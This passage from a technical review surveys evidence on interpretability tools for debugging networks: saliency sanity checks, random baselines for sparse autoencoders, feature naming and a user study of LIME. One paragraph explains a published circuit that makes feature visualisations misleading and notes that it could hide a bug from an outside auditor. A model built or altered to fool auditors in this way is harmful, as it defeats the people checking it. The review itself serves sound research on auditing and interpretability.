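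The experiments show how much the user must know to use each method. To find the hospital tag with a saliency map, an engineer needs an image that contains the tag and must compute the map for the class linked to it. TCAV needs a collection of examples of the tag. SHIFT produces its own list of candidates, but it can miss a cue that has no separate latent in the autoencoder.

False alarms are also easier to check with learned features. An engineer who suspects a latent can switch it off and see whether the predictions change. A saliency map can highlight a tag that the network doesn't use, and the map alone can't be used to detect the error. The engineer can check by painting over the tag, but that test is separate from the map.

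The closest evidence for sparse decision layers is the test by Norrenbrock and colleagues on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. A five-feature layer over frozen features did about as badly as the dense layer. It evidently still used the backgrounds, so its lists should include features that respond to them. The accuracy figures don't measure whether a person would recognise those features. A blurred background would be particularly hard to identify, because although the layer could give a large weight to a feature that detects blur, someone would still have to work out from example images that they had blur in common.

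## Tests against random and simple baselines

Besides planting bugs, researchers can test an explanation method by removing what the network has learned. If the method gives equally convincing explanations for a network with random weights, or when it uses random features, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. Failing such a test is a strong reason not to use a method for debugging, but passing is only weak evidence that it works, because a saliency map that changed arbitrarily whenever the weights changed would also pass.

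Simple baselines, such as an edge detector or ordinary logistic regression, help show whether an easier tool would have given the same result.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet, and of small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They worked from the top layer down until nothing learned remained. They later did the same with VGG-16. In a separate experiment, they trained the small networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their examples. These networks classified over 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to labels should therefore look different for these networks than for ones trained on the true labels.

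Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both experiments. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the map shows signed or absolute values. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, and the absolute values of the map largely kept their rank order. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Displaying absolute values, which makes gradient maps clearer on ImageNet, would hide this change.

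Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline, so a bird, or a digit on a black background, stays visible in the map whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this when they multiplied an image by random numbers in place of a gradient and found that the structure of the image dominated the product.

Plain gradients can also trace outlines without any learning. Consider a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine positions of the filter cover any given pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is

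∂f/∂x = Σ aₘwₘ, summed over the nine positions

where wₘ is the filter weight that falls on the pixel at position m, and aₘ is 1 if the ReLU there is active and 0 otherwise. In an area of uniform colour the nine ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some are active and others are not, which gives the edge a different value. This happens even if the filter weights are random.

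An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird may take the bird's outline in a saliency map as confirmation.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME. LIME's coefficients come from the network's outputs, so they should normally change when the weights are randomized. But its superpixels come from the image alone and tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a few highlighted patches could look sensible even when the network is random.

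### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the result. The digit is the only object in a picture of a digit, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight it. An untrained network may also respond more to the digit than to the empty background. The two maps can then be similar even though the method describes both networks correctly.

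In their analysis the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses. They define the effect of training on the map of an image x as

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that an image like x comes from task t. The 2018 experiments covered only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks on which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible:

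- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from only one of them.

On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the task with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, while the random network's map highlighted both.

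The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass Yona and Greenfeld's version of the test. This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug with a model-independent method, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since both pass.

The 2018 result still matters to an engineer with an ordinary photograph classifier, because guided backpropagation cannot reveal that such a network's weights have been destroyed. The reply also relies on example maps judged by eye. Because its random networks were random in every layer, it doesn't show that guided backpropagation responds to damage in the upper layers alone, which was the planted bug that the method failed to reveal in 2020.

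Scoring saliency maps numerically instead of judging them by eye has its own problems. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a map with the same score for every pixel satisfies several proposed axioms, including implementation invariance. Researchers therefore often delete pixels in order of importance and measure how fast the class score falls. Tomsett and colleagues applied such measures to four saliency methods on a CIFAR-10 network, with an edge detector and random deletion orders as baselines. The scores varied widely between images and depended on details such as whether deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour or a random one. Measures meant to capture the same property also disagreed. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that an engineer can rely on any single map it produces.

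### Random concepts under a linear layer

Sparse decision layers need a similar control, because a linear layer can be accurate even if its inputs are meaningless. Concept bottleneck models show this most clearly. They score named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and feed the scores to a linear layer. Researchers often took high accuracy as a sign that the concept scores were meaningful.

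Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that it is not. Let a frozen network produce d features, and let each of k "concepts" be a mixture of those features with random Gaussian weights. For any class score with weight vector w on the original features, the best linear function of the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

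where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Once there are as many mixtures as features, a linear layer can undo the mixing. For ResNet-50, a dense layer over 2,048 random mixtures could reproduce any decision layer exactly.

Undoing the mixing generally takes nearly all the mixtures, so limiting the number of concepts per class makes it much harder. Srivastava and colleagues measure this number as the average count of nonzero weights per class and control it with glm-saga. The table compares random concepts with their own model, VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from the boxes an object detector draws around them. The table lists percentage accuracy with five concepts per class, and average accuracy over layers with 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 concepts per class.

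| Images and frozen network | Random: 5 | Random: 5–30 | VLG-CBM: 5 | VLG-CBM: 5–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 77.45 | 88.55 | 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 47.21 | 65.73 | 66.48 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 39.63 | 59.74 | 62.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 61.97 | 73.15 | 73.98 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37 | 40.13 | 60.38 | 66.03 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 73.44 | 75.79 | 75.82 |

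The limit of five usually makes random concepts much less accurate than learned ones, but not on the bird dataset with ResNet-18. There, random concepts came within seven percentage points of VLG-CBM and beat LF-CBM, an older concept model that scored 53.51%. The network's features probably separate the species so well that many random mixtures of those features do too.

As with Wong and colleagues' dense layers, reading only the largest weights after training does not replace limiting the number of weights during training. Srivastava and colleagues took three older models trained without such a limit and kept only the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. This changed between 49% and 98% of the models' predictions on birds.

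The ResNet-50 row also gives a rough control for sparse layers over a network's own features. Norrenbrock and colleagues got 58.0% on ImageNet with five unmodified ResNet-50 features per class, compared with 41.5% for random mixtures. The two teams trained their layers separately, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that single features of a trained network carry more information about a class than random mixtures do. Random mixtures are more accurate with more features per class. They average 62% over layers with up to 30 per class, while Wong and colleagues got 72% with about 20 features. A sparse layer could therefore reach much of that accuracy even if none of its features had a meaning of its own.

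### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models of many sizes, some trained and some with random weights. In many settings, latents from the trained and random models scored about equally well on automated interpretability, which measures whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it will be active. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

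Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their three baselines are:

- **frozen decoder:** each latent adds a fixed random direction, and only the encoder, which decides when the latent is active, learns;
- **soft-frozen decoder:** the directions may learn too, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start;
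- **frozen encoder:** a fixed random projection decides when each latent is active, and the directions learn.

The best baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. For example, an edit replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", which should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language spoken in Paris.

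No single baseline achieved all these results. The table shows one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
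| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but both have a trained encoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and probing and interpretability scores depend on that activity, so good scores do not show that random latents suffice. With the frozen encoder, where activity is random, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

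The soft-frozen directions are also partly learned, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length that can be learned. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10%, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so a small learned part seems to be enough for that test.

The editing score averages whether the target fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained autoencoders on the same layer. On that layer and a later layer of Gemma, the test barely distinguishes a working autoencoder from a useless one.

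Across three layers of two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The best baselines therefore "nearly match" trained autoencoders, but training does have an effect. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design report its lead over all three baselines.

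They also generated artificial activations from known features to count how many an autoencoder recovers. Three of four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where it explained 90% of the variance with 20 active latents, and the true features had an average cosine of 0.64 with their closest latents. BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents only on average over a batch, needed 100 active latents to explain 89%, and its average cosine was 0.49. Autoencoders that reconstruct activations well can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover the true features.

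TopK's advantage may not extend to real networks. On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained version as frozen versions of other designs were with theirs. But nobody knows Gemma's true features, so this comparison uses the same scores that fail to separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

### Features that return with a new random seed

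Random directions would fail a test of whether features reappear after retraining. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

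This is hard to reconcile with the idea that directions stay near their random starts. If two directions each kept a cosine of 0.8 with independent starts, they would normally agree only in their learned parts, so their cosine with each other would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. At least for TopK on GPT-2, training must move most directions much further from their starts than a cosine of 0.8.

Removing the features that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained with a new seed damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable features did. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, however, they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so each autoencoder seems to divide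 a real region of the activations in its own way. A feature that disappears with a new seed is therefore a poor unit to name or remove when debugging, although the cue behind it may be real.

Even a stable latent may reveal little about what the network learned, because autoencoders could recover the same directions from a random network if those directions come from regularities in the input text.

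A similar direction does not guarantee a similar effect, because two latents can add the same direction on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest match from an autoencoder with another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if

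‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ is the change from removing the original latent and δ′ the change from removing its match, over all test images. Depending on the layer and the size of the autoencoder, 12% to 70% of pairs passed.

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had frozen random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. The result for random directions is almost guaranteed, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given learned one. The 12% to 70% result is more informative. An engineer who removes a suspicious latent and sees the output change has found a real effect in that network, but another autoencoder may not have an equivalent latent.

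### Adding autoencoders to a set of simpler tools

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with existing tools on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from 2024. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the model's raw activations.

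With so many tasks, a new method will beat the old ones on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks the one with the best validation score for each task and then measures it on test data. They compared the test results with and without the autoencoder probes in the quiver, so that a method got credit only for wins that someone could have predicted from the validation data.

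With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner choosing by validation score would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The probes also did not help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Validation scores can be misleading when training labels are wrong or test data is shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The autoencoder probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on shifted data.

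One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers shifted the data by translating the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

The conclusion can depend on how strong the baseline is. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, autoencoder probes that used only the last token of a text, its final word or punctuation mark, beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the probes could use the whole text but the baselines still used only the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way to use the whole text.

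Autoencoders could still be useful for debugging, since a probe trained on their features can be easier to learn from even if it is no more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues used such probes to find two faults, both in datasets.

### Two faulty datasets

One fault was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76. When the researchers read the sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed, they found that many labeled "grammatical" were ungrammatical. To check, they had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted the label for 25% of them. Native speakers in the original CoLA study had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the 25% figure may be too high.

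Ordinary logistic regression led to the same discovery. Most of the sentences that it called ungrammatical against the label were ungrammatical too.

On sentences with wrong labels, the latent agreed with the majority vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A likely reason is that a probe with many weights can learn the annotators' habitual mistakes, while a single latent has almost nothing to adjust. Over all the sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate when measured against the majority vote. The latent must therefore have done worse on sentences with correct labels, so it is better suited to finding suspicious labels than to replacing the classifier.

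The other fault was in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. Since the probes read only the last token, they could do well by detecting this difference alone.

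Logistic regression also revealed this cue. The researchers ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found its highest outputs mostly on punctuation. This technique gives a readable description of any linear classifier, without an autoencoder.

In both cases, though, the researchers used the autoencoder first and turned to logistic regression when they already knew what to look for. The comparison shows that logistic regression can find the same evidence, but not that someone using it alone would have noticed. Logistic regression also produces a single direction that blends all the cues it uses, whereas an autoencoder could represent a final full stop and another cue as separate latents. Kantamneni and colleagues describe this advantage as theoretical.

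## Measurements of whether features are named correctly

As the wolf detector showed, the weights of a sparse layer are no help in debugging until someone has named the features. The weights are exact, but each name is a post-hoc explanation of a feature and has the same weaknesses as a post-hoc explanation of a class score.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which finding a bug depends on whether the features are named correctly. Its classifier adds up the contributions of sparse autoencoder latents that a multimodal language model (one that reads images as well as text) has named. It correctly labelled one photograph "bridegroom". The largest contribution, 4.07 points, came from a latent named "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", and another 1.27 came from one named for the bodice and skirt of a wedding dress. Together,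 these two latents supplied more than half of the total of 9.74 points. If the names are right, the classifier relied mainly on the bride to identify the groom, which would be a bug worth fixing, but the engineer has not found that bug if the first latent responds to formal clothes in general.

### The naming procedure

Wong and colleagues name an image feature as follows.

1. They rank the test images by how strongly they activate the feature and keep the top few.
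2. They run LIME on these images, with the feature's activation in place of the class probability. The highlighted superpixels show which part of each image activates the feature.
3. They synthesise an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible, by adjusting the pixels step by step along the gradient of hₖ(x). This is called feature visualisation.
4. A person looks at the results and describes what they have in common.

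Wong and colleagues show superpixels in their figures from only the image that activates each feature most strongly. They found these superpixels representative of those from more images, but the additional images also ranked near the top for activation.

On a standard network, following the gradient to activate a feature produces fine-grained patterns that people can't recognise. Wong and colleagues therefore penalise fine detail and favour images that still activate the feature after small transformations. The results are often still hard to read, so their main figures come from adversarially trained networks, where the plain gradient is enough. An engineer debugging a standard network has to work with the less readable images. Wong and colleagues suggest that standard networks may rely on patterns people cannot make sense of. If so, some features have no accurate short name.

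For text, they run LIME on every sentence in the validation set and average the coefficients of each word:

β̂(word) = (1/n) Σ β, summed over the n occurrences of the word

The word cloud shows the 30 words with the highest averages. It uses the whole validation set instead of a few extreme examples, but it discards context, so it can't show, for example, whether a feature responds to "funny" only after "not".

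### Synthetic images

A synthetic image can be unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building a network that gives misleading visualisations. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant M, their circuit amounts to a new unit

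A = ReLU(F − M(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − ME)

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. During synthesis, E is 0, so A equals D and the resulting image shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use such a circuit to hide a bug from an outside auditor.

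Ordinary bugs do not involve a circuit like this, so the same study also tested the unmodified network. It synthesised an image for each class unit, whose correct name is known, and compared the activations this image caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. A score of 1 means the two were as similar as photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were only as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that.

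Even a perfect synthetic image would leave much open, because the maximum of a function says little about its other values. Take two features that depend on snow and fur, each measured from 0 to 1:

h₁ = 0.9 × snow + 0.1 × fur

h₂ = 0.1 × snow + 0.9 × fur

Both functions equal 1, their maximum, when snow and fur are at their maximum, and 0 when both are absent. Their synthetic images could therefore be identical, although only h₁ would point to a bug in a wolf detector. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest outputs doesn't guarantee that we can predict the outputs for other inputs better than by always guessing the middle of the range. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm what it does.

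*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that even with newer methods, the images synthesized for the same unit varied drastically between methods and often collapsed into textures. In a small automated comparison of 100 units with 100 sparse autoencoder latents, the latents were considerably easier to interpret.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Real photographs are a better guide. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The workers then had to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The study collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine image networks.

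Workers answered correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic examples helped less. Adversarial training made synthetic examples significantly more useful for a ResNet-50, which supports Wong and colleagues' choice of network, but photographs still worked far better. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then.

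The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, where the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and it was close to chance with synthetic examples. The workers only had to choose between pictures and didn't have to put anything into words, so a short written name would probably have helped them even less.

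### Names drawn from the strongest examples

The weaker activations matter for debugging because they account for most of a unit's influence on the network's decisions. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. They added up the size of these changes, starting with the images that activate the unit most.

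| Images included, strongest first | Share of the unit's effect, all layers (%) | Share, last block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| 100 | 1.522 | 2.007 |
| 1,000 | 10.22 | 13.59 |
| 5,000 | 31.42 | 39.38 |
| 25,000 | 77.46 | 84.55 |

An image in the top 15 accounts for about nine times as much of the effect as an average image, but there are so few of them that together they account for almost none of it. Two popular automatic naming methods use only the top 15 and the top 100 images, respectively.

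Naming a feature from only its strongest examples does the most harm when the feature responds to several unrelated things. Unit 136 in the last block activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would name it "snow". If the unit had a large weight for a husky class, that name would suggest a spurious correlation, although in many husky photographs the unit might be responding to the dog. An engineer could then spend weeks collecting pictures of huskies on grass to fix a bug that doesn't exist. Naming the unit "dog" would instead hide any real dependence on snow.

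Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single name:

predicted activation = Σᵢ wᵢ P(concept i is in the image)

The description of unit 136 is a weighted sum of concepts that begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method fits the weights with glm-saga, using images from the whole range of activations. To test a description, a separate image-and-text model predicts the unit's activations from it, and these predictions replace the real activations in the network. The descriptions scored more than three times as high on this test as those from earlier methods. But they make explanations longer, because each unit can have up to ten concepts, so a class that uses 20 features could need 200.

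### Names that fail on new data

A name that fits all of a unit's top examples in one dataset can be wrong for its top examples in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated a unit in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The units they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

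Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT. They also agreed that there was one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other. A readable pattern is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature for what its name suggests.

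The same instability could affect the word clouds of Wong and colleagues, which also describe BERT features and use one validation set per task. It may be weaker there because their networks had been trained further on those tasks. But if someone deploys a toxicity filter on a different website, the comments will be different, and a feature that looked harmless in the validation set could respond to something else.

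Names of sparse autoencoder latents can be wrong in the same way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an earlier method had named "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match that name did not activate it at all, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. An engineer who trusted the name and tested a suspected bug on new sentences with such verbs would have seen no effect and might have dismissed a real problem with film titles.

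The evidence on unfamiliar images is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on latents from ImageNet photographs, tested them on sketches, artworks and other unusual pictures, and concluded that the latents generalise. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a latent can detect a new concept accurately and still cover only part of it. These findings are compatible because a classifier adds up many latents and can stay accurate when some no longer match their names. But a diagnosis may depend on the name of a single latent.

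### Automatic naming

Naming thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Early results were poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used names written by GPT-4 to choose which units of a language model to intervene on. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing units at random.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names a unit by having a language model revise its guesses. It starts with a list of ImageNet class names and how strongly each activates the unit. The language model reads the list and proposes a new name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, LINE keeps the name with the highest score. One unit's name changed from "pool table"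 to "weightlifting". For about a quarter of the units, the final name was not in the original list. This is useful for debugging because a fixed vocabulary may have no word for a cue nobody expected.

One benchmark checks a unit's name by generating images from the name and comparing the unit's response to them with its response to other images. The naming method LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 on this benchmark, while three earlier methods scored 0.84, 0.82 and 0.76. LINE used the same image generator as the benchmark, but it still scored higher than the other methods when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different one.

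A name can have a high AUC even if it covers only a small part of what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds equally to 100 vehicles among 10,000 images and to none of the others, but is named "red car", which fits only ten of the vehicles. Red cars activate the unit more than almost all other images do, so the AUC is above 0.99, even though the name is wrong for 90% of the images that activate the unit. The correlation between name and activation is only 0.31. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that AUC and several other common scores fail simple sanity tests and should not be relied on alone.

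Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and also report correlations across a whole dataset between a unit's activation and a separate model's score for how well the name fits each image. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE and 0.041 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. The correlations are probably low partly because the separate model makes errors and because units with several meanings get only one name. Still, an engineer cannot use names this weakly related to activation to work out what a unit does on a typical image. LINE also depends on a generator that can draw the concept, which is a serious limitation for medical scans.

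Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how well names predict the activity of sparse autoencoder latents in image networks. They divided each image into 16 patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model inferred a name for the latent from its activations and the captions for five strongly activating images. It then used the name to predict the latent's activations on the patches of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

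Autoencoders of three designs were tested on three image networks and three datasets. All 27 combinations reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average naming scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK autoencoders had the lowest scores, 0.02 to 0.16, although they had been the best at recovering known features from artificial activations. Other measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with the naming score and with each other, so an engineer can't use any one of them to pick an autoencoder with trustworthy names.

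Some of the low scores may be due to captions leaving out much of what a patch shows. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them lowered one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about −0.01. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62 across 14 images (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two latents, for branches and water, and the language model predicted both better than the average participant did. Chiaburu and colleagues also tested names on the most strongly activating images and random images, a kind of sampling that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns against. The scores might be even lower across the full range of activations.

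### Checking names by editing images

A more direct check is to remove the object a unit is named after from a photograph and see whether the unit's activation falls. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to erase a steam train or a volcano, the activation of the unit with that name dropped almost to zero. The generator sometimes failed to remove the object or added traces of its own, and then it was unclear whether an unexpected result came from a wrong name or a flawed edit.

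Sharma edited both the image and the latent, using a classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy and an autoencoder with 8,192 latents. Sharma chose eight latents that were easy to interpret and looked at the 50 image patches that activated each one most. Even these latents did not match single parts of an aircraft. One responded mostly to the fairings under the wings but also to parts of the fuselage, and another responded to landing gear and sometimes to engines. For three latents, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family. If that family were the Boeing 737, for example, a latent named "landing gear" might respond to something else that all 737s share. Wong and colleagues show their annotators images from two classes to avoid this mistake.

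Sharma then blurred the patch and its immediate surroundings. This changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same image. The rate ranged from 4% for the landing gear latent to 54% for the fairings. Random regions may contain more sky, so part of the difference could arise just because the classifier relies more on the aircraft than on the sky.

Switching off the latent everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. It lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, while blurring lowered it by 4.503. Blurring affects many latents at once, and the classifier seems to rely on several of them. An engineer could therefore be right that the classifier relies on a part of the aircraft, but still fail to fix the problem by removing the latent named after that part. Removing a group of latents might work, but every name in the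 group would have to be right.

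## Studies of what people can do with each explanation

An accurate map or a correctly named feature helps with debugging only if the person reading it can use it. Researchers have tested this with three tasks that are easy to confuse: predicting what a model will output for a new input, noticing that a model is defective, and identifying the defect.

A person can succeed at noticing a defect, predicting a model's output or diagnosing the cause of an error, and fail at the others. Someone who sees a wolf detector label three obvious huskies as wolves has noticed a defect but may not know its cause. Someone who learns that a cancer classifier responds to a purple tint can predict its output well but still mistake the tint for a sign of disease. An engineer needs the diagnosis to choose a repair, but most of the studies measure prediction or noticing.

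### The husky and wolf study

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice and diagnose a planted bug. They trained a logistic regression to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of the Inception network and only 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

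The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. It classified eight correctly but labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

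| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

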